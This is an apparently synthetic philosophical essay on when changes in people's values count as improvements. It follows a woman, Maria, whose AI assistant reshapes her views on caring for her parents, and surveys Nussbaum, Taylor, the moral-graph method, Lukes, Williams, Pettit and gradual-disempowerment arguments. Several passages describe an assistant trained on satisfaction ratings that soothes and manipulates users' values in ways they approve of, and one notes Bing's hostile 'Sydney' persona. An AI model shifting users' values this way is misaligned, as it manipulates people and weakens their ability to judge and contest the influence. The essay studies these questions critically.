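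Nussbaum gives the example of malnourished women near Mahbubnagar in southern India. Their village had no reliable clean water, but they apparently didn't think anything was wrong until a government programme reached them. Afterwards they began demanding water and electricity. If contentment were the standard, the programme would have harmed them, but by Nussbaum's standard they had been badly off all along and their new discontent was an improvement.

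Serene Khader uses a similar standard to define adaptive preferences, which Elster had defined by their lack of autonomy. In her 2011 book, a preference counts as adaptive in the troubling sense if it is inconsistent with a person's basic flourishing, was formed in conditions that were bad for her flourishing, and would probably be given up in better ones. A woman who eats last and least may have thought hard about it and may govern her own life in most respects. Khader can still say that something has gone wrong, because the woman is hungry. But Khader wants aid workers to find out what is wrong by talking with her. Perhaps she thinks she deserves less food, or is giving it to a sick child. *The Importance of Disambiguating Adaptive States in Development Theory and Practice* (2020) supports this general approach and argues that aid workers need to distinguish between the different states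 called adaptive preferences.

Maria doesn't fit Khader's definition, since nobody deprived her of anything, but her mother might. Suppose that after a year without Sunday visitors, her mother says she no longer wants any and is happy with the care machine. On Khader's account, before Maria concludes that the change has done no harm, she should wonder whether her mother would still say this if people visited.

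### Progress without a destination

A list of capabilities leaves out many of the values people argue about. In *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell concentrate on inclusion, the recognition that more people, and some animals, matter morally in their own right. The abolition of slavery is one example. They think people tend to become more inclusive when they are safe and prosperous, and less so when they fear disease or attack, so these gains can be lost.

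Buchanan and Powell also count it as progress when people stop condemning things that were never wrong, such as lending money at interest. Maria could describe her change this way. She used to think that an adult daughter who visited twice a month was failing her parents, and now she thinks this was a harsh rule that kept many women at home. We can't use inclusion to judge whether she is right, because her parents matter as much as anyone else under both her old values and her new ones. The disagreement is about what *she* in particular owes them.

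In *Moral Progress* (2021), Philip Kitcher thinks societies make moral progress by solving particular problems, and he avoids describing any ideal that morality is heading towards. Doctors, similarly, made progress by curing particular diseases without first agreeing on what perfect health would be. But someone has to decide what the problem is, and a slaveholder would have said it was runaway slaves. To settle this, Kitcher imagines a conversation among everyone affected, in which all of them have the best available information and try to find a solution the others could live with. That rules out the slaveholder's answer, but it also moves Kitcher some way back towards judging values by a process. For Maria, the main consequence is that her parents have to be part of the conversation, which they never were in the two years she talked about them with her assistant.

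### Explaining where the old view went wrong

Another approach compares two outlooks directly, without first settling what the best one would be. Alasdair MacIntyre proposed it in 1977, in *Epistemological Crises, Dramatic Narrative, and the Philosophy of Science*. He discusses people who discover that they have badly misread their situation, such as a man who thought his employers valued him and is suddenly fired. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alasdair Chalmers MacIntyre* explains, to resolve such a crisis the man needs both a new interpretation and an understanding of how he could sensibly have believed the old one and how it misled him. He should expect to revise the new interpretation too. MacIntyre contrasts Jane Austen's Emma, who finally learns the truth about her friends, with Hamlet, who never gets a settled answer, and complains that philosophers usually think they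 are in Emma's position.

In *Explanation and Practical Reason*, Taylor (1989) develops this idea into three ways of showing that moving from one outlook to another is a gain.

First, the later outlook may explain the earlier one's difficulties. Followers of Aristotle believed that nothing moves unless something moves it, so they struggled to say what keeps a cannonball going after it leaves the cannon. Theories of inertia explained the cannonball's motion, and also why the Aristotelians had found it puzzling. Nobody can give a similarly good account of moving from inertia back to Aristotle.

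Second, the later outlook may succeed in a way that the earlier one can't explain. Many scholars before Galileo wanted science to show them their proper place in a meaningful universe, and they didn't regard control over nature as a test of knowledge. But their theory also implied that nobody would ever gain much control over nature. Once engineers had plainly gained it, defenders of the theory could no longer dismiss that success as irrelevant.

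Third, the change may itself be the removal of an error. Taylor imagines Joe, who is unsure whether he loves Anne because he also resents her, and vaguely assumes that nobody can do both. When he notices the assumption, he sees that it is false and that he does love her. He knows his new opinion is better because he knows how he reached it, so he doesn't need to judge the old and new opinions against an outside standard. In another of Taylor's examples, a boy called Pete screams at his parents because he half-believes that the eldest child deserves more than the others. He would never have defended that principle, and he gives it up once he notices it.

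Taylor thinks some large moral changes worked in similar ways. In 1757 a crowd in Paris watched executioners torture Robert-François Damiens to death for trying to kill King Louis XV. The onlookers knew pain was bad, but they believed that a terrible crime upset the order of the universe and that a terrible punishment helped to restore it. When people stopped believing in that order, their objection to pain had much less to outweigh it. Likewise, many opponents of equality for women had to grant that women were human beings who deserved respect, but said that women were unfortunately too weak for public life. These claims of weakness turned out to be false when women got the chance to try.

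The test only ranks the two outlooks, and a third might be better than both. It also works only if the two sides share something, even if one of them hasn't noticed it yet. Taylor accepts that sometimes they may share nothing. He says we barely understand what human sacrifice meant to the Aztecs, and he doesn't claim to know in advance that reason could settle every such disagreement.

### The moral graph

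In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024), Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman turn Taylor's idea into a procedure for building what they call a *moral graph*. The graph is a record of human values that is meant to show which values are wiser in which situations, and that developers could use to train language models. They built one with 500 Americans, chosen to represent the country by age, sex and political affiliation. The procedure took participants a median of fifteen minutes.

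Each participant chose one of three questions that someone might ask a chatbot. One was about a Christian girl considering an abortion, one was about a parent whose ten-year-old won't do his homework, and one was a request to describe the weapons that the January 6 rioters used. The language model GPT-4 then interviewed the participant about what a good answer should take into account. If she replied with a slogan, it asked about choices she had made in her own life and what she had paid attention to when making them. It summarised her answers on a "values card", leaving out anything that mattered to her only as a means to something else. Ninety-seven per cent of participants ended up with a card. The system then merged cards that seemed to describe the same value.

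Next, GPT-4 wrote short stories about people who moved from one value to another, and participants judged whether the person in each story had become wiser. Klingefjord and colleagues define "wiser" narrowly. A new value is wiser in a given situation if someone who has learned to choose by it no longer needs the old one there, because the new value clarifies what mattered about the old one or balances it with other concerns. For example, participants agreed that a parent who moves from instilling discipline to igniting curiosity has become wiser, because both values serve a sense of achievement and curiosity serves it better. A parent who moves from igniting curiosity to fostering a healthy family has only started caring about something else.

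When a majority agreed that moving from one value to another was a gain, the researchers drew an arrow between the two. They then ranked the values with PageRank, an algorithm developed for ranking web pages. If some people judge value A wiser than B, and others judge D wiser than A, the first group's votes also count indirectly for D.

The final graph had 85 values and 100 arrows, and the arrows formed only one small loop. So people who disagreed about abortion mostly agreed about which steps were gains. The value that women who had considered an abortion expressed most often, "Informed Autonomy", rose in the rankings as more people took part. This is only one value, but it suggests that the method can find relevant experience without anyone choosing experts in advance.

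The paper's best-known figure, 89 per cent, is harder to interpret because the paper describes it in two ways. In the main text, it is the share of participants who thought their own value had ended up in a fair place in the graph. In an appendix, it is the share of people with a "less wise" value who endorsed the winning value ahead of their own. The second claim is much stronger, since someone can think their value was placed fairly and still think it is the better one.

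One of the published interviews also suggests the method removes some disagreements before anyone votes. A Christian woman began by calling abortion murder. The chatbot eventually offered her a card about helping users follow their religious beliefs. She objected that she couldn't encourage a Muslim or a Buddhist to follow a false religion. The chatbot replied that the card was only about her own values, and she accepted it for "fellow Christians". She had made a claim about what is true for everyone, but it was recorded as a view about how a chatbot should treat people like her. Klingefjord and colleagues would say the interview had found the value beneath a slogan, though she might say it had left out her main point.

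In *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues place the moral graph in a larger family that they call *thick models of value*. A list of someone's preferences shows that she ranks one thing above another, but not why. In such a list, a society's rejection of slavery looks no different from a change of fashion. A plain sentence such as "be helpful" is similarly limited, because it leaves out what helpfulness is for and what should limit it. A thick model restricts what can count as a value, much as grammar restricts what can count as a sentence but leaves people free to choose what to say. One possible restriction, taken directly from Taylor, is that anyone registering a new value has to show that it improves on an old one, for instance by correcting an omission. Edelman and colleagues hope that this will help separate changes people would endorse on reflection from drift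 under outside pressure. They describe the approach as still mostly theoretical, and they list how to tell moral help from subtle manipulation among its open questions.

### Passing the test falsely

Someone whom an AI has changed for the worse could still pass this kind of test. Converts usually have a story about how confused they used to be, and many cults teach their members to tell one. Language models are very good at writing such stories. In the moral graph study, Klingefjord and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to make each step look like a plausible gain in wisdom. They say they don't yet know how far a convincing story can sway people. They suggest replacing the invented stories with real ones from users' conversations, but this wouldn't help if the AI had persuaded users in those same conversations.

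Maria's assistant could easily write her a story:

> I used to think I had to do everything for my parents myself. I was exhausted, and short with my mother. Then I saw that what I had wanted all along was for them to be well looked after.

But it could just as easily write one for a woman who had changed in the opposite direction:

> I used to think it was enough that my parents were well looked after. They were clean and safe, but my mother had little company. Then I realized that I had always wanted them to feel loved.

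Both stories describe a person discovering what she really cared about. Someone who read only the first might well vote that Maria had become wiser. Showing voters both would be a simple safeguard, because the test depends on the reverse step being less convincing.

Another test is whether the earlier person really made the error. Pete would have been embarrassed by his principle even while acting on it. Maria may now say that she used to mistake guilt for duty, but two years ago she would have denied this, and her brother may remember that she enjoyed most of those visits. If only people with the new values can see the supposed error, the story gives us little reason to believe that the change was an improvement.

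In history C, everyone around Maria changed too, so few people may be left to raise such doubts. A moral graph her town drew up afterwards would probably have an arrow pointing towards her new values. A graph from ten years earlier could show that the arrow had once pointed the other way, but not which direction was right.

### Is progress just movement towards us?

Relativists think that values are better or worse only by the standards of some outlook. If so, when we call a change progress, we mean roughly that it brought people closer to our own values. Any society will see its own history as progress, because it judges the past by the values it ended up with. Taylor's test need not persuade a relativist. It shows that some people were confused, judged by their own standards, but two sets of values can both be free of confusion and still conflict.

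Moral realists, who believe in independent moral facts, reply that people can suspect that their own values are worse than values they don't hold. Someone who eats meat may think that her great-grandchildren will be appalled by her, and that they will be right. That would make no sense if "better" meant "closer to my own values". The relativist can answer that she is judging herself by her own deeper standards, such as her dislike of suffering. This answer works for her but not for Chuck, who no longer has that dislike. The relativist can say only that Chuck's cruelty is bad by our standards and fine by his, which realists find unbelievable. Disagreement alone doesn't prove realists wrong, since people also disagree about questions that have a right answer. But realists still have to explain how we learn moral facts, especially if evolution shaped our moral convictions for reasons unrelated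 to their truth.

The British philosopher Simon Blackburn takes a position between the two, which he calls quasi-realism. He thinks moral judgements express attitudes instead of describing a special kind of fact, but he denies that this makes morality depend on our approval. Suppose someone asks whether kicking dogs would be all right if everybody approved of it. We can answer only with the attitudes we have, and by those attitudes it would still be wrong, because we object to the dog's pain. So Blackburn can agree that cruelty is worse whoever approves of it, without needing moral facts. He accepts that we always judge from within our own values, improving some in the light of others, and thinks this is enough.

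This position is attractive, but it is less reassuring to people who worry that their values have already changed for the worse. In 2007 Andy Egan pointed out a difficulty with how Blackburn explains moral doubt. On Blackburn's account, to wonder whether I am wrong about something is to wonder whether some improvement in my outlook would change my mind. If one of my convictions would survive everything I count as an improvement, I can't make sense of the idea that it is mistaken, although I can easily think this about other people's equally stable convictions. Chuck is in the same situation with his own convictions. A realist can say that Chuck, like the rest of us, might be wrong however stable his outlook is.

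### Who writes the list?

Many liberals would agree that Chuck has become worse but still object to an official list of better values. Governments have often been wrong about how people should live, and have enforced their mistakes. A company that trained its assistant to favour the values on its list could influence many more people than a preacher could, and less noticeably. Terlazzo also objects that Nussbaum's account of adaptive preferences shows people only one of the two kinds of respect that an acceptable account would have to show.

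Nussbaum's main reply is that governments should secure capabilities and leave people to decide whether to use them. A man with plenty of food may fast for religious reasons, and nobody should make him eat. This addresses much of the worry about force but less of the worry about influence, because an assistant that never forces anyone can still persuade all its users toward the same values.

Defenders of the view can also point out that judging a change bad doesn't give anyone the right to reverse it. We can think a friend has become greedy without thinking the state should make him less so. And an assistant isn't neutral just because it has no written list of values. In history B, where the company trained the assistant on Maria's satisfaction ratings, the assistant still favoured some values over others, but nobody could object to them because nobody had written them down. That is a good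 reason to state a system's values openly, though the company might still choose bad ones.

### What the parents lose

On this view, we judge Maria's change by what it did to the people involved. Maria sleeps better and has time for her work and her friends. If caring for her parents was wearing her out, these are real gains, and her old values may have demanded too much of her. But she also spends less time with two people she loves, which is a loss even if she no longer misses it.

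Her parents' health may be as good as before or better, since professionals know how to lift a frail man without hurting him. Company is harder to replace. A carer can be kind and good to talk to, but she didn't grow up in the house and may have a different job next month. If Maria's mother has other friends, a visit every other Sunday may be enough. If Maria was almost her mother's only company, the new values are probably worse than the old ones, even if both the old and the new Maria would disagree after the most careful reflection.

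How Maria came to change doesn't directly affect this judgement, so a change for the worse in history B would be just as bad in history A, where she checked the arguments herself. But history B was more likely to end badly for her parents, because the assistant learned only from Maria's ratings, which reflected her relief but not her mother's loneliness. Her parents may lose the most in history C, because the neighbours who used to ask after her mother have changed too, and fewer people visit on the Sundays when Maria stays at home.

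## The view that power over the change decides

Maria's parents had no say in how her values changed, and in history B, where the company trained her assistant on satisfaction ratings, she had very little say herself. On this view, that lack of say was the problem, whether or not her new values are better than her old ones. The legitimacy of the change depends on who could steer it and whether anyone could check them.

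The standards discussed so far depend on one person's approval, reflection or judgement, or on the worth of her new values. Someone could apply all of them to Maria without noticing that the same company's model was also talking to millions of other people. A few companies' models now advise hundreds of millions of people. Whoever controls those models could shift what a whole society cares about, even if each user would think the influence on her was harmless.

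### Power over what people want

In *Power: A Radical View*, the sociologist Steven Lukes distinguishes three dimensions of power. Suppose a town is considering opening a day centre where old people can meet, and a firm that sells care machines opposes it. The firm might win an open vote. It might persuade officials to keep the question off the agenda. Or it might shape residents' idea of what old people need, so that they don't want a day centre. Lukes suggests that getting others to have the desires you want them to have is "the supreme exercise of power" (quoted in Social Theory Applied, *social theory and the problem of power pt 4 the 3rd dimension*, 2013).

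A researcher who looked only for open disputes would miss this third kind, because contented residents don't dispute anything. Lukes also thinks that powerful people can shape what others want without intending to or noticing. That fits history B, where nobody at the company had a view about Maria's parents.

But if nobody is complaining, it is hard to tell whether power produced the contentment. The anthropologist James Scott studied slaves, serfs and other subordinate groups, and argued that they were much less deceived than they looked. They acted content in front of their masters and complained among themselves. His work is a good reason not to assume that people believe whatever the powerful tell them. But Scott's subjects could complain in places their masters didn't control, whereas Maria takes her private doubts to the assistant itself.

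### Would people keep the belief if they knew its source?

Suppose a king's subjects believe in his right to rule because his soldiers punish anyone who teaches otherwise. Their belief does nothing to justify his rule. The philosopher Bernard Williams holds that people's acceptance of a justification for coercive power doesn't count if that same power produced the acceptance. He calls this the critical theory principle, but admits that it is difficult to say when power has "produced" a belief (*In the Beginning Was the Deed*, 2005).

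An AI company doesn't coerce its users. In *Truthfulness, Liberalism, Critique*, a chapter of *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002), Williams looks for a test that covers subtler and unintended influence as well as coercion. He asks whether people would give up a belief if they properly understood how they came to hold it.

He imagines people at the bottom of a hierarchy who believe that it is just. They notice that they believe this only because people at the top taught it to them. They then see that these teachers have the authority to teach it only if the hierarchy is just. Finally, they realise that the teachers benefit from the hierarchy and would probably believe in it even if it were unjust. The teaching then gives them no reason to go on believing. Learning geography at a compulsory school also involves power, but it is different because schoolteachers have no obvious motive to teach false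 geography and pupils can learn the same facts in other ways.

For AI, the test works best on beliefs about AI companies. Suppose most people come to think, mainly from talking to AI assistants, that it is fine for a few companies' assistants to guide everyone's moral decisions. The companies profit from this belief, and training for user satisfaction might well encourage it whether or not it is true. The belief's popularity would then not be evidence that the arrangement is acceptable.

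The test is less clear about Maria's opinion of paid care. Williams thinks a person has no reason to keep a moral belief if she learns that someone else's power is the *sole* reason she holds it and that her holding it serves their interests. The company profited from Maria's relief, but she may also have learned something true about carers. Williams also sees a problem with imagining that she understands how she came to hold her belief. If she judges that history by all her present beliefs, almost any belief will survive, and if she judges it by an outsider's beliefs, the outsider decides. He suggests that people start from what they now believe and criticise it step by step. He adds that they often need an outside influence to start, which is a reason to worry about a society where everyone consults the same adviser.

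Williams wanted to derive standards for politics from politics itself, without first assuming a moral theory. Aytac (2021), in *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints*, argues that the critical theory principle is in tension with that aim. Someone willing to start from moral assumptions can still use the test.

### The kindly master

Philip Pettit defines freedom as living without *domination*, which means not being subject to power that someone can use over you unchecked. Applying this definition doesn't require us to trace where a belief came from. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* introduces the idea with a slave whose master is good-natured and mostly leaves him alone. Pettit thinks this slave isn't free, because the master could start whipping him tomorrow. If freedom meant only that nobody interferes with you, the slave would be fairly free, and he would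 become freer as he got better at keeping his master in a good mood. In an interview with Persuasion, Pettit gives the example of the British Parliament in the 1760s, which repealed the Stamp Act but declared that it still had the right to impose such taxes on the American colonies.

Private parties can dominate people as well as states can, a distinction the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to the Roman republicans. Suppose a company carefully ensures that its assistant presents both sides of every moral question. If the company could drop this policy without telling anyone, its users still depend on its goodwill. Pettit's followers would limit what the company can do unchecked, or make its users less dependent on it, rather than try to make the company kinder.

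People who hold this view disagree about what counts as a check on power. Some think public rules that reliably bind the powerful are enough. Others think the people subject to the power must control it themselves. In Pettit's example, Andrea gives Bob the key to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return it only on twenty-four hours' notice, however much she begs. Bob has power over her but doesn't dominate her, because he is following her instructions. An assistant that challenged Maria whenever she made excuses could be like Bob, as long as she had asked for this and could call it off.

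A chatbot's users are much less dominated than slaves, since they can ignore its advice or delete the app. But switching to another company's assistant helps little if that company trains it in the same way, and giving up assistants altogether gets harder once employers and doctors expect people to use them.

### Changes that nobody added up

Imagine forty people take a Sunday bus to visit their parents in a care home. The company runs the bus only if at least thirty people use it. Eleven of the visitors are exhausted, and each asks an AI assistant whether she could skip her visits for a while. It tells each of them, truthfully, that there are plenty of other visitors for her mother to talk to. All eleven stay at home, and the company cancels the bus. The other twenty-nine still want to go, but many of them can't get there without it. After a few years, visiting on Sundays is unusual, and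 children grow up without expecting to do it.

Each of the eleven got honest advice and made a reasonable decision. Each might have agreed to the advice beforehand and approved of it afterwards. But none of them chose a town where people don't visit their parents.

Some friends might have given the same advice, but others would have told the eleven to keep visiting. A single model tends to give similar advice to everyone in a similar position. If a model with 300 million users leads only one in a hundred of them to visit less, three million people visit less. A reviewer could read thousands of the conversations without finding an objectionable one.

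### When ideas no longer need people to spread them

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends this worry to culture as a whole, including values, habits, art and media. It treats ideas and practices as competing to spread. Until now, they have all needed people to spread them. Some spread because they were useful, like recipes or ways of settling quarrels. Others spread by exploiting people's weaknesses, but an idea that badly damaged a community tended to disappear when that community lost out to its rivals. This put a rough limit on how harmful a culture could become.

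AI may remove the limit, because it could replace people in creating, choosing and passing on ideas. Ideas could then spread because AI systems reproduce them easily, even if the ideas do people no good. An early, mostly harmless example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it and newspapers wrote about it, so it entered the data that companies used to train later models. A few lines of prompting brought out similar behaviour in another company's model.

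This can happen without anyone planning it. People turn to AI because it is patient and cheap, and those who refuse to use it find it harder to take part in the culture around them. In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, human culture flourishes but loses influence, much as many Indigenous artists in North America now produce remarkable work while their cultures remain marginal in the states where they live. In the worse outcome, ideologies that harm people keep spreading because they can survive without human followers.

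This argument is about what could happen, and *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Kulveit and colleagues also acknowledge that the old limit was a weak protection, which allowed slavery to last for thousands of years. They accept that culture shapes what people want, so they propose to judge a culture by its effects on human welfare. That requires some view of what is good for people beyond what they have come to prefer.

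Their argument also raises the possibility that people in general will lose the ability to steer their culture, and there may be no dominant person or group to restrain. Lukes and Pettit mainly worry about a different problem, some people having power over others.

### How a moral AI could make people more selfish

*Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (Ao and Wu, 2026) uses a small mathematical model to show how sensible choices could make a population worse. In the model, people meet in random pairs and either cooperate or try to take advantage of each other. With the paper's illustrative numbers, two cooperators earn 3 each, and two people who both try to take advantage earn 1 each. Someone who takes advantage of a cooperator earns 5, and the cooperator earns nothing.

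There are two types of people, and nobody can tell them apart. Selfish people care only about their earnings. Conditional cooperators get extra satisfaction worth 3 points when both sides cooperate, so they want to cooperate with anyone who will do the same. Without AI, conditional cooperators can trust strangers enough to cooperate only if they make up at least half the population. If they make up a third, everyone takes advantage and earns 1 point, and the cooperators' better preferences don't change the outcome.

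Now everyone acts through an AI agent, and each person can see which kind the other is using. A "moral" AI can only cooperate, while an unconstrained one can cooperate or defect. Anyone using the moral AI is therefore visibly committed to cooperating, so conditional cooperators will safely cooperate with them. With these numbers, three fifths of the conditional cooperators adopt the moral AI, and some people now cooperate where nobody did before.

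Selfish people keep the unconstrained AI and exploit those who have given it up. Ao and Wu's formulas give these average earnings:

| | Before moral AI | After moral AI |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish people | 1 | 1.8 |
| Conditional cooperators with the moral AI | – | 1 |
| Conditional cooperators with the unconstrained AI | 1 | 1.4 |

In the model, whichever type earns more becomes more common, so the share of conditional cooperators falls from a third towards a sixth. As it approaches a sixth, the use of moral AI falls to zero, cooperation disappears, and even the selfish go back to earning 1. Without the moral AI, the share would have stayed at a third, because both types were earning the same.

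Ao and Wu then allow people to refuse to deal with someone after seeing which AI that person uses. If refusing leaves a person better off than being exploited but worse off than cooperating, there is a stable outcome in which everyone uses the moral AI and refuses to deal with anyone who doesn't. Selfish people go along with this because nobody would deal with them otherwise. Everyone earns 3, so neither type gains on the other. In other stable outcomes selfish people still do better, so a right to refuse can stop the decline but isn't guaranteed to.

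Ao and Wu don't test their theoretical model on real people. Values in the model shift only by selection, as one type of person replaces the other. Nobody persuades anyone or changes their own values, so the model can't explain what happened to Maria. It also leaves out reputations, which protect cooperative people in real life. But it shows that a population's values could get worse even if every AI system did exactly what its user chose.

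### Schools, churches and free towns

Schools, churches and markets also shape what people value, and most of us don't think they wrong everyone they influence. People who think the wrong lies in power can reply that they object only to unchecked power. Parents can complain to a school or move their child, and someone who dislikes one church can join another. Where a single church runs every school and nobody may criticise it, many people object for much the same reason. Parents have great power over small children, but children's rights have limited that power and made family life better. Markets can reduce domination by giving people somewhere else to go, though they can also produce results that nobody wanted, as with the Sunday bus.

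So AI companies differ from these older influences only in degree, but the difference is large. No church could rewrite every sermon overnight.

A harder problem is that people can be free of domination and still adopt bad values. A town might have a dozen independent assistants, good newspapers and open meetings, and its residents might still decide that lonely old people are nobody's concern. Maria's mother could speak at the meeting and lose the vote. If only power matters, this change is acceptable, and anyone who thinks it is a loss has to say why the new values are worse. Unchecked power can also do good, for example if someone secretly ended a town's racial hatred. Pettit's followers generally treat freedom from domination as one good among several, so they can accept both points, but they haven't agreed how much weight that freedom should have.

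### What would make the influence acceptable

Pettit wants citizens to be able to contest what public officials decide. Officials should give reasons that anyone can examine, everyone should have an equal opportunity to object, and an impartial body should hear the objections. If AI companies followed the same rules, they would have to explain publicly what they train their models to favour. They would also have to listen to people who don't use their products. Maria's mother has never spoken to the assistant, so a feedback button inside the app is no use to her.

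Giving a government ministry control over the models' moral advice would only move the power somewhere else. An independent body that could hear complaints and demand reasons, but not write the advice itself, would be safer.

People also need several independent sources of influence. Assistants from three different companies are hardly independent if all of them are trained on the same kind of satisfaction ratings. A blunt friend or a local newspaper may add more independence than another assistant.

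Finally, people have to be able to return to how they lived before. They should be able to see a doctor or keep a job without an assistant. The town could pay for the Sunday bus for a few years, even when it is half empty, so that residents can still change their minds. This costs money, and it can't undo everything, because some of the parents will have died by then.

### Who could have objected?

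On this view, History B is wrong even if Maria gained from it and her new values are better. The company had power over what she heard every evening and used that power, through the AI's training, to soothe her. Neither she nor her parents could examine or challenge what the company was doing.

In history A, where Maria checked the arguments for herself, there is nothing wrong with how the assistant influenced her. But if the company could have switched to the methods of history B without anyone noticing, she was in the same position as the slave with the kindly master. The change in her values may then be acceptable even though her dependence on the company is not.

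The verdict on History C depends on whether anyone could have contested the change. If the neighbours argued about it, people who wanted to keep visiting could do so, and the town could have reversed course, then the change was legitimate, even if it was sad for Maria's parents. But if everyone took advice from the same few models, and the bus had stopped running before anyone noticed a change, then it was a loss, because the town never had a chance to contest it.

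## Whether approval counts as evidence when the judge has changed

The people of a town that changed along with Maria might all say, after careful thought, that they are glad they changed. Whether their approval is evidence that the change was probably an improvement depends on how many of them would be just as glad if it had made them worse.

People's approval of a change in their values is evidence of improvement only to the extent that they are more likely to approve after an improvement than after a corruption. If they would be equally likely to approve in both cases, their approval doesn't help us tell which occurred, just as a thermometer that reads 37 degrees for everyone doesn't help a doctor tell who has a fever.

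This question matters only to people who don't think that approval itself *makes* a change good. For them, approval is at best evidence that the change is good, and they need to know how strong that evidence is.

### Two hundred changed people

Suppose 200 people's values change, 100 for the better and 100 for the worse, and we can't tell who is who. The chance that any given person has improved is 50 per cent. Now suppose 90 of the improved people approve of their change, and 30 of the corrupted ones do. Then 120 people approve, 90 of whom have improved, so learning that someone approves raises the chance that she has improved to 75 per cent.

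Now suppose someone chose the influence because it tends to produce approval, so that 85 of the 100 corrupted people approve as well. Of the 175 people who approve, 90 have improved, or about 51 per cent. These numbers are invented, but the same reasoning works with others.

| | Ordinary influence | Influence selected for approval |
|---|---|---|
| Improved people who approve | 90 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
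| Corrupted people who approve | 30 of 100 | 85 of 100 |
| Chance that someone who approves has improved | 75% | 51% |
| Chance that someone who disapproves has improved | 12.5% | 40% |

Complaints become less informative too, and much rarer. In the first case 70 corrupted people complain, and in the second only 15 do.

The 51 per cent doesn't suggest that the change was bad. If we were already 80 per cent confident, for other reasons, that the change was an improvement, this kind of approval would raise our confidence to about 81 per cent.

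Training can select for value changes that people approve of without anyone intending it. A conversational assistant could push Maria's values in many directions, good and bad. If she gives low ratings whenever she dislikes where a conversation is going, training makes such conversations rarer, and most of the bad changes that remain are ones she likes. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, explain that developers train on human feedback because judging a performance can be easier than giving one. Few people can do a backflip, but a program learned to do one from about a thousand human judgements of which attempt looked more like a backflip. I'd add that this works because watching the attempts doesn't change anyone's idea of a backflip, whereas Maria's idea of a good conversation about her parents did change.

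Still, a good rating at bedtime differs from considered approval two years later. Maria might have enjoyed every soothing reply and come to regret them all, so 85 may be too high for history B, where the company trained the assistant on her ratings.

### Who taught Maria her old values?

The origins of Maria's old values are open to question too. She learned largely from her parents that children owe their parents care, and her parents stood to benefit. They praised her when she helped, and she was too young to ask why. If the origin of her new values discredits them, the origin of her old ones seems to discredit those as well. This symmetry objection casts doubt on everyone's values, since nobody chose the influences that first formed them.

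The philosopher G. A. Cohen (2000), in *Paradoxes of Conviction*, found the same problem in his own life. He grew up in a communist home in Montreal and remained an uncompromising egalitarian. He admits it would disturb him to discover an identical twin who had grown up in a politically moderate home and tolerated some inequality, even if the twin had no new arguments.

He also imagines twin sisters separated at birth, one now a devout Presbyterian and the other a devout Catholic. Each knows the other's arguments and has learned to answer them. Then they realise that if they had swapped homes, they would almost certainly have swapped religions.

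Cohen turns this into an argument with three premises:

1. It isn't rational to believe one thing rather than a rival when you know you lack good reason to.
2. You lack good reason if you can't justifiably think your grounds are better than those of people who believe the rival.
3. Many people can see that what separates them from their rivals is upbringing and not better grounds.

It seems to follow that many of our deepest convictions are irrational. Cohen found this hard to believe but couldn't say which premise was wrong. The argument doesn't apply to every belief we grew up with. Someone raised to believe that the earth is round would think it flat if his parents had taught him that, but this needn't worry him, because he has overwhelming evidence that it is round.

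Thinking harder doesn't obviously help. As a student at Oxford, Cohen learned to distinguish analytic truths, such as "All bachelors are unmarried," which are true because of what their words mean, from all other truths. Then he read W. V. Quine, the leading philosopher at Harvard, who denied that any analytic truths exist. Cohen worked hard at Quine's arguments and decided they were bad. But he noticed that most philosophers of his generation who had studied at Harvard agreed with Quine, and he had chosen Oxford over Harvard mainly because Europe sounded more exciting.

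This is awkward for history A, in which Maria checked the assistant's arguments for herself. Cohen had checked the arguments too.

### When a cause should lower confidence

Some causes of a belief are also good reasons for it. In an example from *You just believe that because* (White, 2010), a memory both sustains and justifies someone's belief that Tom's baby is a boy. When learning the cause of a belief worries us, White thinks it is because other intelligent people disagree. He also warns against demanding independent proof that our thinking is reliable, because we couldn't give such proof for all our thinking at once and so would have to doubt everything.

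In *Irrelevant Influences*, Vavova (2016) looks for a rule that takes suspicious causes of belief seriously but doesn't lead to doubting everything. In her main example, you watch a short video as part of an experiment, then read data on pet therapy for elderly patients. The data convince you, and you buy your grandmother a puppy. The experimenters later write to say that half the participants saw a video with hidden cues that steered how they read the data, but they can't tell you which half you were in.

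You can't reasonably argue that you must have been in the lucky half because pet therapy works, since that argument relies on the belief in question. The experimenter may also have been misled by hidden cues at some point in her life, but she has no particular reason to think so and can carry on as before.

Vavova concludes that a person should lose confidence in a belief to the extent that she has good reason to think she is mistaken, and that reason can't depend on the belief itself or the arguments for it. The mere possibility of error isn't enough, and she doesn't have to prove first that she is reliable. By this rule Cohen should be less sure of the analytic/synthetic distinction, since he thought Oxford and Harvard were equally good places to learn philosophy. He could stay confident if he had independent evidence that Harvard students were more in awe of their teachers than Oxford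 students were.

She also rejects White's view that the worry comes from disagreement. If a dictator had brainwashed everyone, nobody would disagree, yet anyone who found out would have reason to doubt their own beliefs.

In history B, learning how the company trained the assistant would be like getting the experimenters' letter. Maria couldn't dismiss it by arguing that, because paid carers really are as good as children, the training happened to lead her to the truth.

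One might object that values leave more room for reasonable disagreement than facts do. Schoenfield (2014) argues in *Permission to Believe* that the same evidence sometimes permits more than one rational response, and that some worries about how upbringing shapes our beliefs then disappear. Perhaps Maria weighed duty against rest reasonably both before and after she changed, and has moved from one acceptable view to another. I think this is often true of values. But as Vavova points out, people can still violate their own standards, for instance through wishful thinking. If soothing replies led Maria to ignore things she thinks matter, such as her mother's loneliness, she has made a mistake even if other people could reasonably share her conclusion.

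### Could evolution have misled everyone?

The philosopher Sharon Street presented a much broader version of the worry in 2006. In Dale and Saad's summary, she argues that natural selection significantly shaped our values, and that we have no reason to think knowing moral truths helped anyone have more children. She concludes that our values are extremely unlikely to match any such truths. Philosophers call this an evolutionary debunking argument.

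Debunking a belief doesn't refute it. In an example inspired by the philosopher Richard Joyce, Dale and Saad imagine you find out that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia. You no longer have any basis for the belief, but it could still be true by luck.

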